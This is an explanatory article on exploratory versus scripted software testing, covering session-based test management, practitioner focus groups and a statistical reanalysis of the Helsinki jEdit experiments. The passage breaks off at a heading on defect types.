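# Exploratory and Scripted Software Testing: What the Comparisons Found and What Applies to Generative AI

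## What exploratory and scripted testing are

Exploratory testing and scripted testing are two ways to find faults in software. In scripted testing, someone writes test cases, which specify inputs, steps and expected results, and a tester runs them later. In exploratory testing, one person learns about the system, designs tests and runs them at the same time, using each result to design the next test.

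Researchers often call the scripted approach test-case-based testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, describe its aim as putting the required knowledge into the test cases, so that testers can run them mechanically by following steps and comparing outputs. The test consultant James Bach (2003) gives the best-known short definition of exploratory testing in *Exploratory Testing Explained*: "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) uses almost the same words in its *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) and adds that the tester evaluates the tests along the way.

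### One function, tested both ways

Take the replace-all command of a text editor, which exchanges every occurrence of one piece of text for another. A test designer with the manual at hand might write three test cases before the command is ready to run:

| Text in the document | Steps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | Find "cat", replace with "dog", press Replace All | the dog sat on the mat; the editor reports 1 replacement |
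| the cat sat on the mat | Find "bird", replace with "dog", press Replace All | Text unchanged; the editor reports 0 replacements |
| Cat cat | Switch on Match Case, find "cat", replace with "dog", press Replace All | Cat dog; the editor reports 1 replacement |

Suppose the command passes all three tests. Anyone can rerun them next month in exactly the same way, and a manager can read the page to see what they cover.

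An exploratory tester tests the same command without a list. She types "cat cat cat" and replaces "cat" with "tiger". The editor produces "tiger tiger cat". The last word should have changed too, and she thinks it may have been missed because it is at the very end of the document or because the new word is longer than the old one. She therefore keeps the same text for her second test and replaces "cat" with "dog", which has the same length. All three words change, so the position alone is not the cause. For her third test, she types "cat" ten times and replaces it with "tiger" again, to see whether more than one word is missed. Seven words change and three do not. That pattern fits a program that records where the document ends before it starts replacing. In such a program, each "tiger" pushes the rest of the text two characters along, and the command never reaches the words pushed past the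 old end.

This invented example slightly understates what scripted testing can do. A fourth test case with several matches and a longer replacement would have caught the same defect, and would catch it again if it came back. But the designer would have had to think of that case in advance, which is much harder than thinking of it with "tiger tiger cat" on the screen.

Bach describes a real session that went the same way. He had four hours to check a photo editor against Microsoft's requirements for Windows compatibility, which included stability. In the menus he found a control for the program's memory use, so he set it to 5 per cent, made a canvas 100 inches square and began applying graphical effects. The "ripple" effect would not run and gave an error saying there was too little memory. Bach now expected that any effect should stop itself in the same way, so he tried others. These churned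 the hard disk for five minutes and then crashed the program. He moved the memory setting to its maximum, expecting another crash, but the whole operating system froze and he lost his notes. About thirty minutes into the session, he had found a problem serious enough to deny the product its certificate.

### Two ends of a scale

Bach describes a scale that runs from pure scripted testing, with every detail fixed in advance, to "freestyle" exploration, in which every test idea arises on the spot. Few testers work at either extreme. Michael Bolton, a tester who has worked closely with Bach, explains in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* that the length of the loop between a discovery and the next test that uses it varies along this scale.

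Bolton gives the example of a tester with a list of automated scripts to run. At the scripted end, the tester runs a script, records the result and goes on to the next, and any idea the tester gets from the result has to wait until someone revises the list. A tester nearer the other end starts with the same list but, on seeing something odd, may run the script again with different data, rewrite it, or switch to a different list, so a result can change the testing within minutes. The slides for a later talk by Bolton, DevelopSense's *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (2015), place vague scripts, fragmentary test cases and charters, which are short statements of what to examine and why, between the two ends.

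The scale began as a compromise between Bach and Cem Kaner, who coined the term "exploratory testing", according to *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015). In 2001 they disagreed about how much freedom a tester needed for the testing to count as exploratory. Bach considered testing exploratory to the extent that the tester controlled the design of the tests while running them and used what the tests revealed. Kaner also required that nobody oblige the tester to follow particular materials or procedures, or to produce materials that others could reuse or review. Bach began to speak of a continuum to accommodate both views.

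By 2015 Bolton had moved the emphasis again, from the speed of the loop to who controls the testing. By that definition, a tester can follow a written plan all day and still be exploring if she is free to abandon it. The two criteria usually agree in practice, because a tester who may not leave the script cannot act on a surprise until somebody rewrites it. Tinkham and Kaner point out in *Exploring Exploratory Testing* that a good tester with a script will leave it to follow up a sign of trouble. A study of "exploratory" and "scripted" testing therefore compares two regions of the scale, and the distance between them depends on how strictly the testers followed their instructions.

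A tester's place on the scale does not determine which techniques she uses to choose inputs. Both exploratory and scripted testers can use boundary-value analysis, for instance, which means testing at the edges of an allowed range, where programmers often make mistakes. *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (Kaner, 2006) gives the example of a programmer who mistypes the condition "A<5" as "A<=5", a mistake that only the input 5 exposes. The ISTQB syllabus describes a defect that two boundary inputs can miss. The program should accept every x up to and including 10, but the programmer has written "x = 10". Testing with 10 and 11 does not reveal the defect, because the correct and faulty conditions give the same result for both values. Testing with 9 does, because the program wrongly rejects it.

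Exploratory and scripted testers can use the same techniques, but they choose their tests at different times. In boundary-value analysis, for example, a script might list the inputs 9, 10 and 11 in advance. An exploratory tester can choose the same three numbers while testing, and if 9 fails, she can try 8 and 0 straight away. Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore taught their students boundary-value analysis and let them use it under both approaches. Kaner says he once called exploratory testing a technique, but stopped after a workshop in 1999. One participant there had listened to the explorers present their methods and could not see how they differed from ordinary test design. Kaner came to agree that the methods were ordinary and that the difference lay in the way of working.

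### Terms used in the comparisons

People use "bug" loosely for three things that ISTQB distinguishes. A person makes an error, the error leaves a defect in the code, and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs. A tester running the program sees only the failure. For counting, a defect therefore means incorrect behaviour that a tester can observe and report, and repeated observations of the same defect count once.

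To judge that "tiger tiger cat" is incorrect, the tester needs an oracle, which is whatever she uses to decide whether an output is right. In a script, the expected result is the oracle. An exploratory tester has to find her own, perhaps in the manual or in her knowledge of how comparable products behave. In Bach's session, the program itself provided one when the ripple effect would not run. Testers with a poor oracle may report faults that do not exist. Itkonen and Mäntylä count such reports as false, along with duplicates and reports that nobody can understand.

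Effectiveness is the number of defects a method finds, and efficiency is the number it finds per hour of effort. Efficiency depends heavily on which hours are counted. If a tester spends four hours writing test cases and two hours running them, and finds six defects, the efficiency is three defects per hour of running but one per hour of total work. Much of the claim that exploratory testing is more efficient depends on whether the hours spent writing test cases are counted.

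Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. Written test cases suit it well because a tester can repeat them exactly. Bach objects that a scripted test that found no problem the first time is usually less likely than a new test to find one the second time. His objection is strongest when the program hasn't changed, since a change to the code may introduce problems that an old test can find. Tinkham and Kaner describe a skilled tester who, after a repair, first repeats the original test to see whether the fix worked, then varies it to see whether the fix was general enough and whether it broke anything else.

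Red teaming is probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour before others find it. A red teamer can work through a prepared list of prompts or choose each prompt based on the last answer, so red teaming can also be scripted or exploratory.

### Where the term came from

Exploratory testing is older than its name. Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) covered "error guessing" alongside boundary analysis, according to Faught's (2002) review of the book. Error guessing means using experience to anticipate where a program will fail, based on its past failures, its developers' usual mistakes and problems in similar products. Itkonen and Mäntylä trace the exploratory approach in textbooks back to Myers, but add that early authors mentioned it without explaining concretely how to do it. Error guessing also differs from exploratory testing, because a tester can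 write the guesses down as test cases and hand them to someone else as a script.

Kaner's term first appeared in print, as far as Bach knows, in Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*. When he coined it is less certain. Bolton's talk gives 1983, during preparation of the book. Kaner (2004), in *How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?*, also says the writing began that year, and a heading in his 2006 keynote, "Exploratory Testing After 23 Years", implies that the term dates from then. But Kaner (2008), in *Exploratory Testing*, says he coined the phrase 24 years earlier, which would be 1984. These are all recollections from two decades later. More of them support 1983, but they may well all rely on one memory of when he started the book, not when he chose the phrase.

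In *Updating some core concepts in software testing*, Kaner calls exploratory testing a "survival skill" for testers in the Silicon Valley of the 1980s, who had to work without complete or trustworthy specifications. He wanted a new term because the usual label, "ad hoc testing", had come to suggest carelessness. By Bach's account, a group of testers adopted "exploratory" instead in the early 1990s and began turning the practice into something they could teach.

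### The dispute between the practitioners

That group became the context-driven school, whose members hold that the right way to test depends on the project. Advocates of documented test plans instead want testing to follow an agreed process that leaves a record. The trial version of the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, which the IEEE Computer Society promoted from 2001 as a consensus document, reflected this view. It described exploratory testing as the most widely practised technique but, as Tinkham and Kaner quote it, advised "a more systematic approach", leaving exploration to real experts who needed a few special tests. Tinkham and Kaner replied that every tester already explores, for instance when trying out an unfamiliar product or narrowing down the conditions that trigger a failure.

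Kaner argues that scripts direct testers to certain comparisons and so lead them to overlook everything else on the screen. People also write scripts early, before anyone knows the program or its risks well. Kaner grants that fixed checks make sense in a factory, where the design is settled and each copy may have the same well-understood flaws. In software, the design is in doubt and a fault in it affects every copy, so looking for the same fault repeatedly wastes effort. The comparison fits less well when developers keep changing a program, because each new version may bring back an old fault.

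Advocates of documentation care most about agreement and control. They rely mainly on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard that includes templates for test documents. InfoQ (2014) quotes its stated purpose as giving organisations a high-quality approach to testing that they can communicate throughout the world. Itkonen and Mäntylä accept that test cases have advantages over exploration for managing and controlling testing in large organisations. Bach himself recommends scripts when testers must account for their work to others, or when a test must run identically each time as a benchmark.

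Testers nevertheless petitioned against the standard in 2014. Bolton, writing on DevelopSense, called it bureaucracy with very little in it about actual testing. A complaint on Satisfice, Bach's company site, was that the standard's makers had shut out the context-driven school because its members would never accept templates. Stuart Reid, who convened the working group, answered the charge that big business drove the standard. DevelopSense quotes him as saying that his seven editors came from a government department, a charity, a university and three consultancies, and that one was semi-retired. His answer left open whether the standard's templates help anyone find defects. BSI, the British standards body, reports that many organisations have adopted the documentation part and that national members voted to keep it, but neither fact shows that it improves testing.

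The two camps have since moved closer, at least on paper. ISTQB now teaches beginners that exploratory testing is a useful complement to more formal techniques, especially when specifications are poor or time is short. In 2015 Bach and Bolton dropped the term "exploratory testing" from their own teaching because they held that all testing is exploratory to some degree. Bolton called scripting "the guest in the house of testing". For most of this time neither camp had measurements to support its position. Bach wrote in 2003 that no valid study had compared the productivity of the two approaches. He offered anecdotes instead, including a telecom manager's claim that his exploratory testers found four times as many problems as scripted testers in the same period, but warned that such anecdotes proved nothing.

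## How exploratory testing is organised: charters, sessions and levels of freedom

A manager can follow the progress of scripted testing by counting test cases, but exploratory testing has no list of cases to count. Jonathan Bach (2000) described the difficulty of keeping track of exploratory testers in *Session-Based Test Management*. He and his brother James were leading a team that tested whatever a demanding client needed at short notice, including problems that were hard to reproduce and areas that fell between other teams' responsibilities. He expected that if he only asked testers what they had done that day, some would give detailed notes and others would say little more than "I tested stuff".

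The brothers' solution, session-based test management, lets the tester choose the tests but divides the work into blocks, each with a purpose and a written report at the end. James Bach writes on Satisfice that he and his brother pioneered the process at Hewlett-Packard.

### From charter to debriefing

The process starts with a charter, which might be to analyse one function, look for a particular kind of problem or check a set of repairs. The Bachs' team kept its charters in a shared folder, each on an otherwise blank report form, and a tester who finished one session picked the next from the folder. When the client wanted extra testing, the team could point to the folder and ask how urgent the request was compared with the charters already there.

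The tester then works on the charter without interruption from meetings, email or phone calls. A normal session lasts about 90 minutes, a short one about 45 minutes and a long one about two hours, though the team did not time them strictly. She chooses her own tests. She may leave the charter to follow up a problem elsewhere that looks important, which the Bachs called opportunity testing. If she can't make progress, she abandons the session and starts a different one.

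Before the session ends, the tester writes a report that includes the charter, her name, the starting time, roughly how she divided her time, her notes and any data files she used. She lists bugs and issues separately. A bug is a concern about the product, whereas an issue is a question or obstacle that affects the testing or the project.

The last step is the debriefing, a short talk between the tester and the test lead. Jonathan Bach's agenda for it has the acronym PROOF: past (what happened), results (what the tester achieved), obstacles (what got in the way of good testing), outlook (what remains to be done) and feelings (how the tester feels about it). The lead makes sure he understands the report, coaches the tester and decides whether the charter needs another session. The lead debriefs new testers as soon as possible after a session, but may cover several sessions in one talk with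 an experienced tester. When the team tried dropping the debriefings, the reports became so poor that the measures taken from them were meaningless.

### An example report

Jonathan Bach's article includes one of his own reports, dated 30 May 2000. His charter was to analyse the View menu of the mapping program MapMaker and report on areas of potential risk. He started at 3.20 pm and recorded a short session, all of it spent on the charter.

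In his notes he listed the menu commands and wrote that he had touched each of them but had concentrated on zooming with various combinations of map elements on display. He also listed risks, such as the program drawing a map element wrongly or a user having an old version of the CD in the drive. He did not write down the steps or inputs of any test, so a colleague could learn from the notes which areas he had covered but could not repeat his session exactly.

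He reported three bugs. When he zoomed in as far as the street names, the program asked for the second CD even if it was already in the drive. When he zoomed in quickly, the street names did not appear. The program also showed signs of instability with a slow CD drive or little video memory, but he was still investigating this and had not yet entered it in the bug records.

Both of his issues concerned the oracle. He did not know which details should appear at which zoom level, or how a user should interact with the small locator map. He could recognise missing street names as a fault without a specification, but he might easily have overlooked a missing minor road. Someone designing a scripted test would have faced the same question earlier, when filling in the expected results.

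He reported his time as 65 for designing and running tests, 25 for investigating and reporting bugs, and 20 for setup. These figures should be percentages, but they add up to 110. Scaled down to total 100, they are about 59, 23 and 18 per cent, or roughly 27, 10 and 8 minutes of a 45-minute session. The error matters little because the team asked only for rough estimates. More precise records would have taken time away from testing.

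### What the team measured

Setup is any work that makes testing and investigation possible, such as configuring equipment, reading manuals and writing the report. Investigation begins when the tester sees something that might be a problem. The team counted time as setup or investigation only when that work interrupted testing. If a test kept running while the tester looked into a bug, the whole period counted as testing. So if a report shows half testing and half investigation, the tester could have done about twice as much testing without those bugs. This complicates any count of defects per hour, because a tester who finds many defects early has less time to look for others.

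The brothers wrote a program that checked each report for consistency and combined the figures by tester, day and product area. It calculated the time outside sessions by subtraction, taking a full day as 5.333 sessions (eight hours in 90-minute blocks). Over two months, the team spent 28 per cent of its working time on testing, 10 per cent on investigation and setup combined, and 1 per cent on opportunity testing. The other 61 per cent fell outside sessions. That left about two sessions per tester per day, although Jonathan Bach expected three.

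He concluded that some continuing obstacle was holding the testers back. The figures do not show what it was, because the time outside sessions is whatever the reports do not account for. It includes meetings, debriefings and probably some testing that nobody wrote up. The 1 per cent for opportunity testing probably also understates how often testers left their charters, because when a tester had spent almost a whole session on something else, the test manager rewrote the charter to fit what she had done.

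The counts were more useful for planning. Suppose the team can manage 200 sessions in the next four weeks, the product has 25 major areas and the developers deliver two new versions a week. Each area can then have one session per version, and a manager who wants more sessions for some areas must take them from others or find more time. The number of sessions measures how much attention an area gets, but not how well the team has tested it. Jonathan Bach warned that some testers are far more productive than others and that a "silver-tongued" one could mislead the manager.

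A colleague of his feared that senior testers would resent the paperwork. He conceded that good testing does not strictly need this structure and recommended it for situations where accountability is especially important. He gave no figures on whether testers find more defects in sessions than with scripts or without a set structure.

### Early accounts from industry

The first outside evidence came from practitioners who wrote about trying exploratory testing in their own projects. Itkonen and Mäntylä review three of these accounts, from 2002 and 2003.

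James Lyndsay and Niel van Eeden introduced sessions at a company in the United Kingdom. They listed the testing tasks separately, as "test points", and used sessions only as a unit of time. Their main results were better visibility and control. The test manager could see what the testers were doing, and the testers could see how much work they had done and how much remained. Developers came to trust the testing team more. Lyndsay and van Eeden also reported that the product was more stable and had fewer outstanding defects.

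The gains in visibility are believable, since the reports give the manager new information. The effect on the product is harder to attribute. According to StickyMinds' *Adventures in Session-Based Testing*, a summary of their paper, the better test results helped make the case for changes throughout development, and those changes may also have improved the product. The company had previously tested ad hoc, so its experience suggests that organised exploration works better than disorganised exploration, but it had no scripted testing to compare with. Lyndsay's later advice is consistent with this. In Workroom Productions' *Adventures in Session-based Testing*, the description of a talk on two case studies, he recommends sessions particularly for test teams that spend their time reacting to emergencies.

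Medical software offers a closer comparison, because regulators require manufacturers to test every requirement. Wood and James (2003) complained that this produced repetitive tests and too much paperwork, and directed testers towards covering requirements and code instead of finding defects. They proposed adding exploratory sessions to the standard methods. They thought sessions worked best when the testers were independent of both the developers and the people doing the formal verification. Sessions were most suitable, they thought, for parts of a product that users interact with heavily and whose results a tester can quickly check.

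David James makes a similar claim in *Squeezing Bugs out of Mission-Critical Software with Session-Based Testing*. Drawing on eight studies, he reports that finding a defect in sessions cost a twentieth of what it cost in formal verification, and that sessions held after formal verification still found an average of 50 defects per product. These are large effects, but his summary of the talk does not explain how he counted defects or costs. Formal verification also has to show that the product meets each requirement, so much of its cost goes towards producing evidence for the regulator. A second round of testing by different people will usually find something new, whatever method they use, so a fair test would also have to count what formal verification finds after the sessions.

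Regulation does not rule out sessions. Andelkovic, in *Exploratory Session-Based Testing...with a Twist*, reports that external auditors accepted them at Maquet Critical Care, which makes medical equipment and also tests against requirements. The auditors' approval is evidence that session reports make the work accountable, as the Bachs intended.

In the third account, *Managing High-Speed Web Testing*, Våga and Amland (2002) had two days to test a web publishing system for a multinational company before it went into use. They describe themselves as "rather inexperienced test managers" and had no specifications for the system. Their 14 testers, mostly future users with two days of training in exploratory testing, worked in pairs. According to Itkonen and Mäntylä, the testers reported about 150 defects. The developers needed three months to fix the 65 most critical ones, and the company then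 released the system with limited functions.

The testing was clearly worthwhile because it stopped a bad release, but the result is hard to use as a measure of efficiency. Fourteen people testing for two days is 28 person-days, or between five and six reports per person-day, but counting the two days of training halves that rate. The number of reports also reflects how faulty the system was, since the developers were still changing it as the release approached. Nobody tried scripted testing on the same system, and test designers would have had trouble writing expected results with no specifications and so little time. Våga and Amland showed that novices can explore productively under pressure, but it remains unknown whether they would have found fewer defects with a script.

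### Five levels of freedom

All three accounts treat exploratory testing as a single approach, although a charter can give the tester a lot of freedom or very little. *Exploratory Testing: One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) divides the range between exploratory and scripted testing into five levels, based on what the charter contains.

| Level | What the tester receives | What the tester still decides |
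|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the product to test | Everything else |
| High exploration | One or more general goals | How to pursue the goals |
| Medium exploration | Goals plus restrictions, such as detailed goals, priorities, risks, tools, functions to cover or a test method | The steps and the data |
| Low exploration | All of this plus the steps to follow | The data |
| Fully scripted | Steps and data | Nothing during the test |

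Practitioners in one focus group wrote charters for adoptable storage, a phone feature that lets a memory card serve as internal storage. At the high level, the charter contains only an instruction to verify the feature. At the medium level, it includes instructions to try cards of different speeds and sizes, move a card to another device and extract files from it, and use earlier problems as a source of ideas. At the low level, it lists the equipment, gives the test high priority because data must not be lost, and sets out the steps: insert the card, set it up as internal storage, copy content to it from a PC, read the content on the phone and save. A fully scripted version would also name the content to copy.

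This classification is practical because anyone can tell the level from the written instructions. It does not capture whether the tester may abandon those instructions, which is the deciding criterion in Bolton's later definition.

Ghazi and colleagues held focus groups on the levels with 20 practitioners at four companies in Sweden: Axis Communications, Ericsson, Softhouse Consulting and Sony Mobile Communications. The groups at Axis and Sony rewrote an existing test case at different levels and discussed which factors influence the choice of level. The groups at Ericsson and Softhouse rated the levels on those factors in a survey and talked until they agreed.

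The practitioners favoured freestyle and high exploration for finding serious and unknown defects. They also thought these levels were quicker to prepare, easier to maintain and more motivating. One remarked that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". Another said the advantage applied only to testers who know where the faults may be. Newcomers may see what experienced testers have stopped noticing, but they may also not know enough to recognise a critical defect.

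Scripted testing was judged better for reproducing defects, checking requirements and showing conformity with standards or laws. The practitioners considered coverage hard to trace at the two freest levels but easy from the medium level onwards, so a charter that names the functions to cover may satisfy a manager without prescribing any steps. They disagreed about learning. Some thought exploration gave a better understanding of the system, while others said a beginner would be lost without a script. One suggested having beginners explore with a mentor who could answer their questions. Several would use free exploration early in a project and later turn the best tests into scripts for regression testing.

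The participants at Ericsson and Softhouse were mainly veteran testers with a strong focus on exploratory testing. Axis already tested with a high degree of exploration, but the other three companies relied mainly on scripts. The participants had not worked at every one of the five levels they were judging. The rewriting exercise at Axis and Sony gave participants there some practice in writing charters, but they did not test with the charters for long enough to learn how many defects each level finds.

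### Dividing the testing time at Ericsson

In *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues used such ratings to recommend how to divide testing time. They adapted the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s to show how individuals see a subject. Each person rates a set of alternatives on scales between two contrasting descriptions. Here the alternatives were the five levels, and the focus groups at Sony and Axis had supplied 17 scales, such as "better learning" against "poor learning".

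Seven Ericsson testers with 15 to 24 years of experience took part. Five of them filled in the grid beforehand, rating each level's effect as 1 (negative), 2 (neutral) or 3 (positive). The group then settled its disagreements by discussion and divided 100 imaginary dollars among the scales according to their importance for a new product. Seven scales received money. The method multiplies each rating by the dollars for that scale and adds up the results for each level. A level's share of the total across all levels is its recommended share of the testing time.

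| Scale | Dollars | Freestyle | High | Medium | Low | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking requirements | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Reproducing defects | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding unknown defects | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tracing coverage | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Changing test cases | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filling knowledge gaps about new requirements | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
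| Encouraging critical thinking | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | 180 | 200 | 260 | 240 | 230 |
| **Recommended share of time** | | 16% | 18% | 23% | 22% | 21% |

Freestyle and high exploration together receive 34 per cent. The Ericsson testers were spending about 20 per cent of their time on exploration, so Ghazi and colleagues advised them to consider doing more. In their conclusion they raised the figure to "40% or more", which does not follow from the calculation. The rating of 4 is also a mistake, because the scale ends at 3, but correcting it does not change the 34 per cent.

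A bigger problem is that the advice to explore more comes largely from the formula, which spreads time fairly evenly whatever ratings the testers give. Even a level with the worst rating on every scale would receive about 8 per cent of the time if all the others had the best. If the testers had given every level the same rating on every scale, each would have received 20 per cent, and the two freest levels together 40 per cent. Those two levels actually received 34 per cent, so the testers rated them below average once their priorities are taken into account.

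The result also depends on how the group divided its dollars. The two freest levels would have received 50 per cent of the time if the group had put all its dollars on finding unknown defects, and 20 per cent, the same as in the testers' existing practice, if it had put them all on checking requirements.

The ratings were less settled than the final grid suggests. On finding critical defects, three of the five testers who filled in the survey gave scripted testing the highest rating and two gave it the lowest. After the discussion, the group agreed on the lowest. They had disagreed partly about what makes a defect critical and partly about whether a tester would know where to look. This scale received no dollars, so the reversal did not change the recommendation, but it shows how far discussion alone could move a rating. On changing test cases, the group gave freestyle the lowest rating and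 scripts the highest, the opposite of what the four focus groups had reported. The wording may have confused people, since the negative end of the scale reads "resilient to change test cases".

The grid therefore records the opinions of a few experienced people after a discussion. None of them tested the same program at different levels and counted the defects. Their long experience, which included exploratory testing, is a reason to take their opinions seriously, but their current work was mostly scripted, which may have influenced their ratings. Ghazi and colleagues offer the method as an aid to discussion, warn against treating the percentages as the decision, and call for studies of what each level achieves. Itkonen and Mäntylä did count defects in experiments with students, but they compared only exploratory and test-case-based testing, not the levels in between.

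## The Helsinki experiments on a text editor, 2007 and 2014

Itkonen and Mäntylä ran their first experiment with their colleague Casper Lassenius at Helsinki University of Technology and published it in 2007. They knew of no earlier experiment comparing exploratory with test-case-based testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä published a replication with students from a later year in the 2014 volume of *Empirical Software Engineering*. In both experiments, students tested jEdit, a free text editor for programmers, once with test cases they had written themselves and once by exploring.

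### Two sessions of 90 minutes

The 79 participants in the first experiment were master's students on a software testing course. Over half had worked in software development for more than a year, but only about a fifth had any professional experience of testing. The researchers took version 4.2 of jEdit, which already had defects, and seeded it with more. They divided the functions to be tested into two sets. Set A covered opening and saving files and basic editing, and had 25 seeded defects. Set B covered searching, replacing and the functions for editing program code, and had 24.

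Every student wrote test cases for one of the sets before the sessions and explored the other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sessions | Write test cases for set A | Write test cases for set B |
| Session 1, set A | Run the test cases | Explore |
| Session 2, set B | Explore | Run the test cases |

The students had 90 minutes for testing in each session. They did not see the version of jEdit with the seeded defects until the session, but they could use the ordinary version while they wrote their test cases, so they knew the program better than many test designers do.

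Itkonen (2011) reports in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* that the students found an average of 7.04 defects when exploring and 6.37 with test cases. The p-value is 0.088, above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the approaches were equally effective, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time.

Students found more defects on average with exploratory testing on both sets of functions, 6.28 to 5.36 on set A and 7.82 to 7.35 on set B. With either approach, they found more in the second session. They may have improved with practice, or the defects in set B may have been easier to find. Everyone tested set B second, so it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

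Students found 556 defects by exploratory testing and 503 with test cases, counting each defect once for every student who found it. Exploratory testing's lead came entirely from less serious defects. It was ahead by 61 among defects that the researchers classed as normal, minor or negligible, and behind by 8 among severe and critical ones. Itkonen also reports that the two approaches did equally well on the seeded defects, so the lead came from defects that jEdit already had.

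These figures cover only the time in the sessions. Writing the test cases took the students about seven hours on average, so scripted testing took 8.5 hours in total and exploratory testing took 1.5. Per hour of total work, the students found about 0.75 defects with test cases and 4.7 with exploration.

### The replication without a time limit

Many students in the first experiment complained that they had too little time. If they could not finish their test cases in 90 minutes, the experiment had tested an incomplete version of the scripted approach. For the replication, Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore removed the limit and let students work on their own over a few weeks, asking them to test thoroughly enough to form a good picture of the program's quality. To keep the workload reasonable, they split set B into two smaller sets, one for searching and replacing and the other for editing program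 code. These sets contained 48 known defects, half of them seeded.

Fifty-two students took part, but the analysis covered 51 because one completed only some of the work. The date line on their report form begins with 2006, so they probably did the testing before the first experiment was published.

| Average per student | First experiment, exploring | First experiment, test cases | Replication, exploring | Replication, test cases |
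|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 7.04 | 6.37 | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| False reports | 1.03 | 2.08 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| Hours writing test cases | 0 | about 7 | 0 | 14.12 |
| Hours testing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.58 | 5.35 |

This time students found on average 0.59 more defects each with test cases, but the difference was again not significant (p=0.093). Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that the time limit may have disadvantaged the scripted approach in the first experiment. The number of defects per student fell for both approaches, but the features were different and had fewer defects to find, so the fall can't be used to judge the value of extra time.

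The students spent 19.47 hours on scripted testing, more than four times as long as on exploration. Nearly three-quarters of that time went into writing the test cases. Individual students took between 5 and 30 hours to write the test cases and between 1 and 13 hours to explore. The students recorded these hours themselves. Itkonen and Mäntylä told them that the hours would not affect their marks, but could not check the figures.

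The time spent writing test cases had doubled since the first experiment, although each student now had only about half as many functions to cover. Perhaps the students wrote more because they knew they would have time to run all their tests. The course also graded the quality of the test cases, which gave students a reason to polish them more than finding defects required. A company might spend much less time on the same functions, so the fourfold difference in hours is specific to this course.

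Even so, writing the test cases faster would not have made the scripted approach more efficient than exploratory testing here. The students took slightly longer to run their test cases than to explore. If they had been given the same test cases ready-made, the two approaches would have found about the same number of defects per hour.

### Two ways to calculate defects per hour

Itkonen and Mäntylä report 1.49 defects per hour for exploration. Dividing the average number of defects by the average number of hours gives a lower figure, 5.47 / 4.58 = 1.19. Both are correct. The published figure averages the students' individual rates, which gives fast students a lot of influence, while the lower figure is the rate for the whole group. If one student finds five defects in one hour and another finds five in nine hours, their individual rates are 5 and 0.56 per hour, which average 2.8, but together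 they find ten defects in ten hours, or 1 per hour.

A manager who wants to know what a team will find in a given number of hours needs the ratio of the averages.

| Defects per hour in the replication | Average of individual rates | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Test cases, running time only | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| Test cases, writing and running time | 0.33 | 0.31 |

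Exploratory testing's lead over running the test cases was 13 per cent with the first method, which was not significant (p=0.130), and 5 per cent with the second. Its lead over the whole scripted approach was about fourfold with either method, far too large to be due to chance.

The 2007 data show the same pattern. Itkonen and Mäntylä later calculated from them that exploration had found 0.34 more defects per hour than test cases, excluding the time spent writing the test cases, and 1.64 more including it. The figure of 0.34 is correct only if each session lasted two hours, so they seem to have counted the instructions and the questionnaire as well as the 90 minutes of testing.

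### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Itkonen and Mäntylä conclude that there is no difference in effectiveness between the approaches in the context of their experiment. Their tests don't support a conclusion that strong, because data with a p-value above 0.05 are compatible with no difference but may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how large, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The paper does not include one for the replication, but the published figures are enough to reconstruct it:

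1. The test cases found 6.06 − 5.47 = 0.59 more defects per student.
2. Itkonen and Mäntylä used a paired t-test, which compares each student's two results. With 51 students, a two-sided p-value of 0.093 corresponds to a t-value of about 1.71.
3. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.59 / 1.71, or about 0.345.
4. For 51 students, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.01 standard errors to each side, which is 0.69. It therefore runs from 0.59 − 0.69 = −0.10 to 0.59 + 0.69 = 1.28.

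The true effect of using test cases could thus be anything from 0.1 fewer defects found per student to 1.3 more. The upper end would be a 23 per cent improvement over exploration. Many companies would want to know about a gain of that size, though they might not think the gain worth 15 extra hours per tester.

An interval can be calculated in the same way for the first experiment. Both approaches had a standard deviation of about 2.46 defects. Treating the results as two separate sets of 79 gives a standard error of 0.39 and reproduces the published p-value of 0.088. The interval runs from 0.1 fewer defects with exploration to 1.4 more. The upper end is again an improvement of 23 per cent, this time over testing with test cases.

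Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that they may have missed a small difference. They calculate that their comparison had a power of 0.39, so if the true difference were as large as the one they observed, a study of this size would find a significant result only 39 per cent of the time. They add that the difference went in opposite directions in the two experiments, so the testing approach is unlikely to be its only cause.

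The reversal may not be due to chance alone. Exploration led by 0.67 defects in the first experiment and test cases led by 0.59 in the replication, a swing of 1.26. The combined standard error is about 0.52, so the swing is 2.4 standard errors wide. If the difference between the approaches had been the same in both experiments, a swing at least this wide would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. The calculation is rough, because the students tested different sets of functions and nobody planned the comparison in advance. But it is a reason not to average the two results and conclude that the approaches do not differ. A change between the experiments, such as in the time limit, the features or the order of the tasks, may have affected which approach did better.

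### The kinds of defects they found

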